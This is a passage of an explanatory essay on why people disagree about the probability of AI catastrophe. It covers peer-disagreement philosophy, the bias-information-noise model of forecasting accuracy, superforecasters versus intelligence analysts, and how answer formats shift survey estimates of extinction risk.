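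Suppose that a safety test flags 70% of AI models as deceptive. The engineer thinks this result is four times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. The economist thinks it is four times as likely in a safe world, because a test that flags so many models is probably faulty. If both started with a 10% probability of catastrophe, she would move to 31% and he would move to 3%. Testing another thousand models would measure the rate more precisely, but it wouldn't show whose interpretation is correct.

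Doubts like the economist's can be reasonable. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that nuclear residue at three sites in a country looks like proof of a secret weapons programme, but residue everywhere suggests that the instruments are faulty. In their model, two people can each be nearly certain that they will learn the truth and that the other won't.

The result doesn't apply to every kind of doubt. If the probability people give to very surprising rates falls off fast enough, their estimates still converge. The result is also consistent with Aumann's agreement theorem, because the two people have different priors about what the evidence means.

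### How far can you discount someone else's judgement?

People who refuse to change their estimates often say that the other person has poor judgement. Philosophers have studied when this is fair, mainly in disagreements between epistemic peers. Kelly (2006) uses the term for people who are equal in qualities like intelligence and thoroughness and in their exposure to the relevant evidence and arguments.

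Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006) argues that you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. Otherwise, you could conclude that you are the better judge just by counting each disagreement as your peer's mistake. Christensen is sympathetic to splitting the difference and calls such views "conciliatory". Kelly's *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) rejects equal weight and argues that what you should believe depends on your total evidence. On his view, a peer's opinion is part of that evidence but doesn't cancel the rest. Weatherson's *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* (2013) adds that the equal weight view undermines itself, because its supporters would have to become less confident in it when peers reject it.

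The engineer and the economist aren't peers in Kelly's sense, because they have different evidence. Splitting the difference between 36% and 2% would give 19%, but the right answer was 10%. Elga has another rule for a guru, an adviser whose judgement you trust completely, which is to believe what you expect she would believe if she also had your extra evidence. An economist who trusted the engineer this much and had no evidence of his own would adopt the engineer's estimate of 36%.

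Most listeners would trust her less than that. If the economist thinks there is an even chance that her 36% is baseless, he should average 36% and 10% to get 23%. He would have to be about 96% sure that it is baseless to go no higher than 11%. A record of false alarms might justify that much doubt, but by Elga's argument, her disagreement alone does not.

### What private information predicts

If private information explains the gap between two people's estimates, comparing the estimates should usually narrow the gap, and the person with less evidence should revise more. The better-informed person may be right to keep her estimate, as the engineer does when the economist has nothing to add. If neither person revises, private information becomes a much weaker explanation for the gap.

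Private information can still explain why people disagree if they haven't really exchanged estimates. The 1,321 researchers in the 2023 survey weren't replying to one another, so the spread in their answers is weak evidence of whether they would converge. Private information can also explain disagreement that remains after a brief exchange, or after one in which people give bare numbers and listeners can't tell how much evidence is behind them. Distrust can also prevent agreement, even if the speaker is honest and well informed.

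Know-how that is hard to put into words is a weaker reason for continued disagreement than it seems. A listener who trusts the engineer can update on her estimate even if she doesn't explain her sense of which problems keep coming back. He should still adjust his own estimate, but by less than he would for a precise figure, because hers will be noisy.

If people trust each other's honesty and competence and have compared their estimates and evidence at length, private information can't explain any remaining disagreement. That disagreement must come from different priors, different readings of the evidence or bias. The sceptical and concerned groups did not converge when they debated AI risk, but that alone doesn't show which of these explains their disagreement.

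One way to find the source of the disagreement is to ask each person what estimate they would give if they were sure the other's figure was an honest and competent reading of real evidence. If the economist answers 10%, he and the engineer disagree about how far to trust her. If he still answers 2%, trusting her more won't bring their estimates closer, and they should compare their priors and what each thinks the evidence means.

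## How can bias, information and noise be separated in forecasting records?

In the coin game, a few dozen rounds are enough to distinguish the forecaster who saw the first toss from the one who saw an unrelated toss. Real forecasters are harder to tell apart because most are partly informed, partly biased and partly noisy, and a Brier score combines all three in one number. Satopää and colleagues built the BIN (bias, information and noise) model to estimate how much each contributes to a group's score. The model requires the group's forecasts on many questions and the answers to those questions.

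### A hidden total and a forecaster's reading of it

The model starts with everything that bears on whether an event will happen, including things that nobody can know yet. One question in the data was whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. Each relevant fact adds to or subtracts from a total, and the event happens if the total is above zero.

Call this total T. Nobody observes it, but Satopää and colleagues assume that across questions it follows a bell curve with mean m and a variance of 1. The mean determines the base rate, which is the share of events that happen:

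base rate = Φ(m)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If a fifth of the events happen, m is −0.84.

A forecaster sees some of the relevant facts, misses others, and picks up some things that have nothing to do with the outcome. Her overall impression is her reading of the total, R. Three numbers describe how R relates to T:

- Bias is μ = E[R] − E[T], the gap between her average reading and the average total. It is positive if she tends to overestimate the chance of "yes".
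- Information is γ = Cov(R, T), the covariance of her reading with the total, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. It runs from 0 for someone who knows nothing relevant to 1 for someone who knows everything.
- Noise is δ = Var(R) − Cov(R, T), the variance of her readings minus that covariance.

The noise formula subtracts the covariance because even a well-informed forecaster's readings should vary from question to question. If she picks up only relevant facts and weighs them correctly, her reading is one part of the total, and its variance equals its covariance with the total. Any variance beyond this covariance must come from something irrelevant.

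### From a reading to a probability

The forecaster then has to turn her reading into a probability. The model assumes that she takes the reading at face value, as if it had no bias or noise. The facts she hasn't seen make up the rest of the total. They could push either way and have a variance of 1 − γ, so her probability that the total is above zero is:

p = Φ(R / √(1 − γ))

Suppose her information is 0.36, which makes √(1 − γ) equal to 0.8. A reading of −0.8 then gives a forecast of Φ(−1), or 16%. With an upward bias of 0.4, the same evidence would produce a reading of −0.4 and a forecast of 31%. Noise raises her readings on some questions and lowers them on others. If her noise is 0.64, its standard deviation is 0.8, and a shift of that size would turn the 16% forecast into 50% if upward or 2% if downward.

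Unlike the first forecaster, a better-informed one can give 2% without being overconfident. Someone with information of 0.84 and no noise would divide the same reading of −0.8 by 0.4 instead of 0.8, because much less remains unknown to her. Events that she puts at 2% happen about 2% of the time.

### Why noise makes people overconfident

If the noisy forecaster knew about her own errors, she could correct for them. The right probability given her reading would be:

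p = Φ((m + k(R − m − μ)) / √(1 − kγ)), where k = γ / (γ + δ)

The number k is the share of the variance in her readings that reflects information. In the example it is 0.36, so after removing any bias she should move only 36% of the way from the average total to her reading. With a base rate of 20% and no bias, the reading she reports as 2% supports a probability of about 12%, and the reading she reports as 50% supports about 28%.

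Noise doesn't make forecasts consistently too high or too low, but it can put a forecaster's estimates too far from the base rate in both directions, which is true overconfidence. Satopää and colleagues therefore count overconfidence as an effect of noise, and use "bias" only for forecasts that are too high or too low overall. Someone who calls a confident AI researcher biased may mean what they call noise.

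Bias and noise look different on a calibration plot, which compares forecasts with how often the events happened. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues use simulated forecasters in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* to show that bias moves the points up or down, while noise rotates them. Noise can rotate them in either direction. If the irrelevant things a person notices tend to contradict the relevant ones, her forecasts are too close to the base rate, and she is underconfident.

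### What the Good Judgment Project's forecasts showed

From 2011 to 2015, thousands of volunteers in the Good Judgment Project forecast geopolitical events for a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Satopää and colleagues selected the yes-or-no questions that had been open for at most 180 days. They coded each question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, which happened about 19% of the time. Their main analysis used the forecasts that stood 30 days before each question resolved.

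At the end of each year, the project named the most accurate 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters" and put them in teams together. The table compares them, on the same 140 questions, with untrained volunteers who worked alone.

| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters | Contribution to the improvement, as a share of the untrained group's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.36 | −0.09 | 15% |
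| Information | 0.32 | 0.60 | 8.1% |
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 | 23.5% |
| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.08 | |

The superforecasters had almost twice as much information as the other group, but their lower noise improved their scores more. The two groups' 95% ranges don't overlap for either information or noise. The difference in bias is less certain, with a 90% probability that the superforecasters were less biased.

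On the model's scale, the two groups' forecasts were spread almost equally widely, with standard deviations of 1.40 and 1.48. But information accounted for 68% of the variance in the superforecasters' forecasts and only 24% in the untrained group's. A researcher can therefore tell little about whether a group's members know anything from the spread of their estimates, and has to check whether the estimates correlate with the outcomes.

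The comparison can't show what made the superforecasters better. The project chose them for their accuracy, and noisy forecasters were unlikely to qualify. They had also received training and worked in teams. The project's randomised experiments are better evidence about causes. A tutorial on probability reduced noise among people working alone from 0.91 to 0.70, but left their information at 0.34 and their bias almost unchanged. This surprised the researchers, who had designed the tutorial to reduce bias. Putting trained people in teams improved all three measures. Information rose from 0.31 to 0.45, noise fell from 0.77 to 0.54, and bias fell from 0.42 to 0.31.

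### How to divide the credit

The percentages in the table need careful interpretation because bias, information and noise interact, so the share of improvement credited to each can depend on the order in which they change. In an example from the BIN paper, half of all events happen, and a group with no information and unlimited noise says 0% or 100% at random, for a Brier score of 0.5. If the group got perfect information first, its score wouldn't improve, because the noise would overwhelm the information. Removing the noise would then bring the score down to 0, so noise reduction would account for the whole improvement. If the noise were removed first, everyone would say 50%, for a score of 0.25, and adding perfect information would then bring the score down to 0, so each change would account for half the improvement.

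Satopää and colleagues calculate each part's contribution in every possible order and average the results, a method from game theory known as the Shapley value. In this example, the method attributes 0.375 to noise and 0.125 to information. It attributes 55% of the gap between the untrained volunteers' forecasts and perfect ones to noise, about 25% to bias and 20% to missing information.

These are shares of the model's expected Brier score, which differs somewhat from the actual score. Putting the table's estimates into the model's formulas gives expected scores of about 0.25 for the untrained group and 0.13 for the superforecasters, while their actual scores were 0.19 and 0.08. The model gets the gap between the groups about right but makes both groups look less accurate than they were.

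A poor fit could also make the noise estimates too high, because the model may count anything systematic it leaves out as noise. Satopää and colleagues tested for this in a pilot experiment in which people predicted the moves of computer programs playing a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal. They showed one group about twice as many past rounds as the others, which added information. For another group, they flipped a few moves at random, which added noise. For a third, they flipped moves only from cooperation to betrayal, which added bias. The model detected each of these changes.

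Forecasters can also reach nearly the same score in different ways. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one language model to forecast news events, rewarding each with a different scoring rule. On 965 new questions, a copy rewarded with the Brier score averaged 0.1648, one rewarded with a logarithmic score averaged 0.1653, and the original model averaged 0.1861. The BIN estimates suggest that the Brier copy gained the most information but was barely less noisy than the original, while much of the logarithmic copy's improvement came from lower noise.

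People who use forecasts can remove much of the noise from an informed but noisy source by averaging several of its forecasts, but averaging can't add information that a steady, uninformed source lacks. If AI experts and superforecasters had equal Brier scores, the experts could still have private information, because noise in their forecasts could offset its benefit to their scores.

### When forecasters correct their own errors

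The BIN model can separate bias, information and noise only if forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. Suppose the forecaster with information of 0.36 and noise of 0.64 does know, and corrects every forecast with the longer formula above. Her forecasts then follow exactly the same pattern as those of someone with no bias, no noise and information of γ² / (γ + δ), which is 0.13, so no record, however long, could distinguish the two.

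Satopää and colleagues therefore assume that people are unaware of the errors that remain in their forecasts. This is plausible in a tournament that rewards accuracy, since people who want a good score will remove any errors they know about. It is less plausible for an engineer who has a strong hunch about AI risk, knows that her hunches are unreliable and moves her estimate towards the average. The model would classify her as poorly informed instead of noisy.

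The mistake would hardly matter to a listener, because 0.13 is all the information he can get from her forecasts anyway. The same formula shows how much the untrained volunteers lost to noise. They had picked up about half as much information as the superforecasters, but a listener could have used only about a fifth as much from their forecasts (0.08 compared with 0.41).

The model also assumes that people report what they believe, and even superforecasters may not always have done so. About ten days before questions closed, they became more biased than ordinary teams, with forecasts that were too low. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some were trying to come first. A person who believes 5% and says 0.5% will score slightly better 19 times in 20 and much worse the other time. This hurts her score on average, but it could win her the tournament. Public estimates of AI risk aren't scored,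 so people who make them have even less reason to report what they believe if a different number would help them in some other way.

### Could the model be applied to AI risk?

A researcher couldn't apply the BIN model to estimates of extinction, because there are no outcomes to correlate them with. She could apply it to the same people's forecasts of nearer events, such as AI test results or new laws. If insiders have useful private information about those events, the model should estimate a higher γ (information) for them than for outsiders. If they are only more confident, it should estimate a higher δ (noise).

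Separating bias, information and noise requires many forecasting questions. In simulations by Satopää and colleagues, the estimates grew steadily more precise as the number of questions rose from 10 to 200, and their comparisons on real data used between 87 and 191. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and domain experts forecast threats to humanity, has produced far fewer resolved questions. *Assessing near term accuracy in the existential risk* scores the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and the tournament covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI.

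Those questions may also be too different to pool. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated improvements in climate technology. The two errors would partly cancel in a single bias figure for the whole set, so forecasters who were wrong about both subjects could look unbiased.

Writing more questions about AI would help with both problems. Turtel and colleagues generated more than 8,000 questions from 18 months of news, so a few hundred on AI should be feasible. But the model treats questions as independent, and many questions about AI depend on how fast the technology improves. A group that guessed the pace correctly would be right about dozens of test results at once and would look well informed after one lucky guess. The Good Judgment Project avoided most of this by asking about subjects as unrelated as bond yields and Arctic sea ice. Forecasts on different questions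 still had an average correlation of 0.12, which simulations suggest is too low to distort the results much.

The results would also describe groups, not individuals. The model assumes everyone in a group has the same bias, information and noise, so it could show that staff at AI companies know more on average than outsiders, but not that a particular employee's 10% estimate is well founded. Satopää and colleagues would like to estimate bias, information and noise for each person, but this requires estimating how everyone's information overlaps, and they don't yet know how to ensure that the estimated overlaps are logically possible. For example, two people can't each have more than half of all the information without sharing some of it.

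Even a clear result for a group might not carry over to extinction, as with any test based on near-term forecasts. Satopää and colleagues do argue that probabilities for one-off events are meaningful. Their questions were all about such events, and training and teamwork couldn't have improved the forecasts if they had meant nothing. This is a good reason to take such forecasts seriously as a class, but the argument relies on known outcomes, so it can't show which extinction estimates are good.

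### What a single round of estimates can show

Most surveys of AI risk collect one estimate from each person on a question that hasn't resolved. In their paper on combining forecasts, Satopää and colleagues point out that such data aren't enough to fully separate noise from differences in information, but that extreme disagreement requires some noise.

Suppose that on some questions one calibrated forecaster says 5% or less and another says 95% or more. If the event happens, the first was badly wrong, and a calibrated forecaster can be this wrong on at most 5% of questions. If it doesn't happen, the second was badly wrong, and the same limit applies. The two can therefore be this far apart on at most 10% of questions. They can never say 0% and 100% about the same event, as some of the AI researchers did in the 2023 survey, so at least some of those answers must contain noise or bias.

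The gap between the sceptics' 0.1% and the concerned group's 25% isn't wide enough to show noise by this argument, because two calibrated people who share a prior of 5% could be that far apart on as many as 15% of questions. A researcher who suspects noise in those estimates could instead change something that has no bearing on AI risk, such as the form in which people answer, and see whether the estimates change.

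### How the answer format changed estimates of extinction

*Forecasting Existential Risks*, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 report on its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, describes a survey of 912 members of the public, all college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%.

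In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample gave their estimates by filling in the X in "1 in X". They first saw ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. Their median for extinction from AI was now 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower than in the first survey. Taken literally, this makes extinction from AI a third as likely as a given newborn becoming president.

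New evidence about AI cannot explain the change, because the respondents had learned only what some other probabilities are. A person who starts at 1 in 30 million would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 600,000 to reach 2%. The change is also far larger than the 250-fold gap between the sceptics and the concerned group.

The survey doesn't show which change was responsible, because the follow-up introduced both the new "1 in X" format and the examples. The examples may have lowered answers by making tiny probabilities seem normal. Percentages may have raised them, since people rarely use percentages below 1%. Some people may also have misunderstood the new format. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may take 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. If so, some respondents might have written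 a large X to express a large risk.

Estimates this small can be unstable even when the question stays the same. *Public opinion about existential risk* describes two surveys by a researcher named Greenberg, each of which put an identically worded question to more than 200 online workers. The median was 1% in one survey and 0.00001% in the other, a 100,000-fold difference.

The respondents were more consistent when comparing risks. In percentages, their median for extinction from any cause was 5%, which is 2.5 times their median for AI. In the "1 in X" format, it was 1 in 15 million, which is twice their median for AI. They seem to have had a fairly stable view of AI's share of the danger, but almost none of how large the danger is.

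Within one survey, everyone answers in the same format, so the format acts as a bias that shifts the whole group's answers in one direction. Across surveys, the format varies for reasons unrelated to whether AI will cause extinction, so it adds noise. The format's effect isn't information in either case, but someone who compares a percentage from one survey with odds from another could easily mistake it for a disagreement about AI.

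The follow-up doesn't show that experts would be as easily swayed. Many of them had thought about the question for years, and superforecasters are used to working with small probabilities. But an effect a thousand times smaller would still change an estimate by a factor of 600. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the tournament, that even skilled forecasters have a limited ability to anticipate rare or unprecedented events.

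An outsider should therefore check for noise before crediting a confident estimate to private information. He can do this before the outcome is known by asking the forecaster for her estimate twice, some weeks apart, once as a percentage and once as odds. If her two answers differ by as much as she differs from her critics, there may be no real disagreement to explain. If they match, the estimate is at least a settled opinion, but it could still be wrong, since a forecaster who mistook an unrelated coin toss for the real one would also give the same answer twice.

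## Does access to secret information improve forecasts?

Intelligence analysts offer a good test of whether private information improves forecasts, because they have secret evidence and many of their forecasts resolve within months. The published data support a narrower claim than the best-known one, which is that superforecasters using only public sources beat analysts with classified information by 30%. If secret information helps as little as the best-known claim suggests, an outsider has less reason to defer to a confident forecaster who hints at having some.

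### Where the 30% figure came from

The 30% figure comes from *More Chatter Than Needed* (Ignatius, 2013), a Washington Post column of 1 November 2013. A participant in the IARPA forecasting project had told Ignatius that its top forecasters were about 30% more accurate than the average analyst with access to intercepts and other secrets. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, later adopted the claim. Its paper *Superforecasters* (Karvetski, 2021) said that superforecasters were over 30% more accurate than analysts who forecast the same events with classified information.

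People who repeat the figure often cite a 2015 study led by Seth Goldstein, a programme manager at IARPA. Ignatius can't have taken it from that study's final results, because its questions ran from the autumn of 2013 to the early summer of 2014, and fewer than 20% had closed when his column appeared, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two Good Judgment executives. They suggest he may have seen results from the year before, but they don't know.

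### What Goldstein and colleagues compared

The analysts in Goldstein's study used the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which ran on the US government's classified network from 2010 to 2020. Participants bought and sold shares in events, using points instead of money. If a share that pays one point when an event happens trades at 0.60, its price implies a probability of about 60%. About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts on the market, according to Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*.

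The study covered 139 questions that both the analysts and the Good Judgment Project's volunteers had forecast. It measured accuracy by the Brier score, averaged over the days each question was open and then over all the questions. The Project's best method scored 0.15, which was 34.7% better than the classified market's 0.23 (calculated from the unrounded scores).

That method was an algorithm called All Surveys Logit. It combined the latest forecasts from people who had stated their probabilities directly, giving more weight to those with better records, more expertise and more promising psychological profiles. It then pushed the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%. This last step makes sense when forecasters have different evidence, like the two people who watched different coin tosses, because the average of their forecasts is then less extreme than their combined evidence justifies.

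The 34.7% therefore reflects how the Project combined its forecasts as well as who made them. The Project also ran a prediction market in which volunteers from the public traded without secret information. This market did about as well as the analysts' market, according to *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a research consultancy's review of the evidence. A simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. So the volunteers did worse than the analysts, equally well or better, depending on how the researchers combined the volunteers' forecasts.

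An account quoted in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* also suggests the two markets were about equally accurate. According to that account, the Project beat the analysts' market by 25 or 30 percent, which is about the same as the superforecasters' lead over the Project's own market.

The study had no group made up only of superforecasters. All Surveys Logit drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters. Goldstein and colleagues also chose this method after seeing how the Project's methods had scored, which favours whichever method was luckiest. They replied that several other methods scored within 2% of All Surveys Logit.

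The tie between the two markets is better evidence about secrecy than the 34.7% is, because both sides used the same kind of platform. But it doesn't show that secrets are useless, since IARPA's questions had to suit a public tournament and so probably left out the subjects on which secrets matter most. Analysts may also have traded outside their own fields. One commenter on the review, who had co-written a white paper on government forecasting, imagines an expert on the Horn of Africa forecasting the price of the rouble. He adds that classified markets have a limited pool of traders, which makes it hard for prices to reflect everything the participants know. Noise could therefore have cancelled out any benefit the analysts got from better information.

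### Good Judgment's response

Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler concede that imprecise language on Good Judgment's website added to the confusion. They say the company has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst, and that the Project had no market for superforecasters until the year after Goldstein's comparison.

They offer an indirect comparison instead. In that later year, the superforecasters' market and an algorithm, All Surveys Logit, forecast the same questions, and the company's chief data scientist found no statistically significant difference in accuracy. The algorithm had beaten the analysts' market by 34.7% the year before, so a superforecaster market might have beaten it too.

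This evidence is suggestive, but it combines results from two different sets of questions, and failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. Even if the superforecasters had beaten the analysts on the same questions, the result would be hard to interpret, because the superforecasters were also selected for accuracy, worked in teams and made less noisy forecasts. To isolate the effect of secret information, a study would have to select and train analysts in the same way as superforecasters, or give classified files to half of a group of superforecasters.

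### Analysts' reports against the classified market

Most intelligence analysts write reports, not numerical forecasts. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared such reports with a classified prediction market. Both sides had access to secret information, so the study tests what analysts do with it, not whether having it helps.

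Stastny and Lehner took 99 forecasts from 41 reports, each of which reflected the consensus of leading analysts from several agencies. The reports used phrases like "we assess with moderate confidence". They turned the forecasts into questions, such as whether two armed groups would have a lethal confrontation before a given date, and posted them on the market. Five experienced analysts who hadn't written the reports then read them and estimated the probability that each report implied.

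On average, the market's probabilities were 0.302 away from the outcome (counted as 0 or 1), and the probabilities that readers took from the reports were 0.416 away. The market had newer information, because the questions about each report were posted 13 to 237 days after it was published. But the market's lead was largest, at 0.170, when the delay was 35 days or less, and only 0.017 when it was more than 50 days. If newer information had caused the lead, longer delays should have increased it. When readers re-estimated what each report implied in light of current events, their average error fell only to 0.394.

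Mandel (2019) objects in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate* that the readers were partly reporting their own opinions. They gave their own forecast for each question just before reading the report, and those forecasts had a correlation of 0.52 with the probabilities they then attributed to the reports. Readers whose own forecasts were more accurate also attributed more accurate probabilities to the reports, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five readers.

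Mandel also calculated Brier scores that Stastny and Lehner had left out:

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Probability attributed to the report | 0.252 |
| Reader's own forecast before reading | 0.194 |
| Classified market | 0.188 |
| Reader's own forecast after reading | 0.150 |

Analysts working alone had therefore matched the market. Mandel concludes that the study can't show whether the market beats traditional analysis. His objection is strong, because vague reports leave a lot of room for a reader's own views. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the readers' interpretations of the same report differed by at least 50 percentage points.

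The reports may still have contained useful evidence. In 37 cases, a reader's own forecast moved away from what the report implied. One reader started at 60%, took the report to imply 75% and ended at 25%. Of these revisions, 32 improved the forecast. Stastny and Lehner take this as a sign that readers learned from a report's analysis even when they rejected its conclusion. But only 18 of the 99 events happened, so a reader who lowered an estimate for any reason was usually moving in the right direction.

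That low rate also suggests the analysts were overconfident. Someone who knew nothing about the subjects and said 18% every time would have had a Brier score of about 0.15, better than the market and much better than the reports. Nobody knew the 18% figure in advance, but it is close to the 19% rate of change in the Good Judgment Project's questions. The event happened in 8 of the 24 cases where readers took a report to imply a probability of 60% to 80%, and in 4 of the 15 cases where the market gave a probability in that range.

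People with access to secret information aren't always overconfident. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 2,013 forecasts from intelligence reports and found very good calibration, with some underconfidence. When the analysts called an event likely, it happened somewhat more often than their wording implied. Mandel suggests that analysts may hedge because they have to answer for their mistakes, a pressure that someone giving a personal estimate of AI risk may not feel.

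The agencies also made little use of the forecasts from their own market. One official told Samotin and colleagues that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited the market. Of the 25 national security professionals they interviewed, 60% blamed bureaucratic politics, and 48% blamed a lack of awareness that such forecasts could be accurate.

### The secrecy heuristic

People also seem to give information more weight when they know it is secret. In one of three experiments in *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014), people recommending which foreign political candidates the United States should favour relied more on information labelled secret than on information labelled public.

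In another experiment, people read two real government policy papers from 1995, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council, about whether the United States should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. The government had already released both papers, so the researchers, as they explain in The New York Times' *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, could present either one as secret or public without changing the text. Readers rated a paper's quality higher when they thought it was secret. People also thought national security decisions were wiser when they believed the information behind them was secret.

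The experiments show that a secrecy label changes people's judgements, but they don't show that people trust secrets too much. A reader who can't check a document's facts might reasonably take secrecy as a sign that someone thought the facts valuable. To show that people overrate secrets, researchers would have to use forecasts with known outcomes and compare the weight people gave secret evidence with the weight it deserved.

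An analyst who overrates secrets would give too little weight to public evidence that points the other way. The experiments don't show whether professional analysts do this, but if they do, it could explain why access to secrets gave the analysts' market no visible advantage.

### Do professional forecasters trust their own information too much?

Economists have better data for measuring how much weight private information deserves. Every quarter, about 40 professionals forecast growth, inflation, unemployment and other figures for the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. The questionnaire prints the latest official figures beside the answer spaces, so researchers know some of the public information every forecaster has seen. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, used this to test how forecasters treat the rest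 of what they know.

They begin with how far each forecaster changed her prediction for a given quarter since the last survey, and divide the change into parts:

change = constant + γ × public surprises + η × old forecast + remainder

The public surprises are the differences between the latest official figures and her earlier predictions of them. A regression finds the values of the constant, γ and η that best fit the data. The remainder is whatever the regression can't explain, and Adam and colleagues interpret it as mostly private information.

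They then test whether these parts predict her later error, meaning the outcome minus her forecast:

error = constant + β₁ × explained part + β₂ × remainder

If she is rational, β₁ and β₂ should both be zero, because she knew both parts when she made the forecast and would already have corrected any predictable error. A negative β₂ means she overreacted to her private information. Suppose she raises her growth forecast by one percentage point, of which public data explain 0.2 points and her private information the other 0.8. If β₂ is −0.5, we should expect her reaction to the private information to make the forecast 0.4 points too high, so she should have moved only half as far on it.

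Adam and colleagues found a negative β₂ for the vast majority of the 14 economic series they studied, at almost every horizon from one to three quarters ahead. Forecasters also stuck too closely to their old forecasts and, in most cases, reacted too little to public news.

Adam and colleagues also checked whether the remainder contained real information or only noise. If forecasters have separate, noisy clues about the economy, averaging the clues should cancel out much of the noise. The researchers replaced each person's remainder with the average remainder of all forecasters that quarter, and forecast errors fell substantially for nearly every series. When they used only the part of the remainder that was unique to each person, errors rose.

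This check alone can't show overconfidence, because even a rational forecaster doesn't see the others' clues when she answers, so she can't remove the noise from her own. The negative β₂ is the evidence for overconfidence.

It is less certain that the remainder is all private information. The average could also reflect public news that the questionnaire leaves out, such as a fall in share prices. Adam and colleagues reply that a few common factors drive most economic series, so 14 official figures should capture most public news. They found similar results when they added changes in the average forecast as another public signal.

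They then estimated how much noise forecasters think their private clues contain. For most of the series, forecasters behaved as if the standard deviation of the noise were between a fifth and a half of its true size.

*Biased Surveys* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2023) also finds that forecasters overreact to information that only they have, but attributes this to strategic incentives rather than mistaken beliefs. For example, a forecaster who wants to stand out has a reason to exaggerate what only she knows. *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information* (Jiang and Chen) finds that analysts who predict company earnings give their private information too much weight on average, and do so more when they have more to gain or less to lose by it. It concludes that incentives matter more than psychological bias. If so, some of these forecasters may state overconfident numbers while holding better-calibrated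 beliefs.

How far ahead people forecast may also matter. The New York Fed (2024) found that professional forecasters' judgements of their own uncertainty were consistent with rationality for shorter-run forecasts, but not for forecasts more than a year ahead. Most estimates of AI risk cover much longer periods.

### Do people follow others when they should?

In laboratory experiments, the experimenter knows what information is private because they hand it out. In a typical game, the experimenter randomly picks one of two states, A or B, and players take turns guessing which it is. Each player gets a private clue and can see earlier players' guesses, but not their clues.

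Suppose each clue is right two-thirds of the time. The first two players guess A, and the third player's clue points to B. If the first two were following their own clues, their guesses make the odds 4 to 1 in favour of A. The third player's clue halves the odds to 2 to 1, so she should ignore it and guess A.

Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined data from 13 such experiments. He found that the average player goes against her own clue only when the odds that it is wrong exceed 2 to 1, although she should do so whenever they exceed 1 to 1. The third player in the example would face odds of exactly 2 to 1. When following others was the better choice, players did so less than half the time. He judged which choice was better by how often each turned out to be right, so this result already accounts for earlier players' mistakes.

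Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel found a smaller bias than Weizsäcker had in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?* (2012), which analyzed 30,683 decisions, largely the same ones. Weizsäcker had estimated the accuracy of the clues from the data, although the experimenters had told players the true figures. Chance variation in those estimates can make rational players look biased. With the true figures, players followed others in 60% of the cases where they should have, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis, and the average player switched at odds of about 1.6 to 1. When their own clue pointed to the better choice, players followed it 92% of the time.

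Players in these games knew how reliable their own clues were, but they could still have made this mistake by underrating what other people's choices revealed. An expert on AI risk could likewise judge her own evidence correctly and still be overconfident because she gives too little weight to the evidence behind other experts' estimates.

### How one person can be both informed and overconfident

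A simple calculation shows how someone can have useful private information, trust it too much and still forecast better than people without it. Suppose that two economists start with the same inflation forecast, and that its squared error averages 1. One of them then gets a private clue that equals the true figure plus noise with a variance of 1. If V is the average squared error of the starting forecast and N is the variance of the noise, the best weight to put on the clue is:

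w = V / (V + N)

Here w is 1/2, so she should move halfway from her old forecast to the clue. Her average squared error for any weight is:

error = (1 − w)² × V + w² × N

If she gives the clue the best weight, her average squared error is 0.5. But suppose she thinks, like many of the professional forecasters, that the noise has half its true standard deviation, and so a quarter of its true variance. She then moves 80% of the way to the clue, and her average squared error is 0.68. Her private information still makes her more accurate than her colleague, whose error is 1, but she is truly overconfident because her error is more than three times the 0.2 she expects.

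With a worse clue, the same mistake can make her less accurate than her colleague. If the noise has a variance of 4, she should move a fifth of the way toward the clue, which gives an error of 0.8. If she again thinks the standard deviation is half its true value, she moves halfway and her error is 1.25, which is worse than if she had no clue.

Evidence that someone has private information, such as a job at an AI company, therefore doesn't show that her estimate is justified, but she may know something useful even if she is overconfident. In both examples, a listener who knows her starting forecast and how far she overrates her clues can correct for her overconfidence. He should adopt five-eighths of her change in forecast when the clue is good and two-fifths when it is poor, rather than ignore her.

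## Did AI experts forecast AI progress better than superforecasters?

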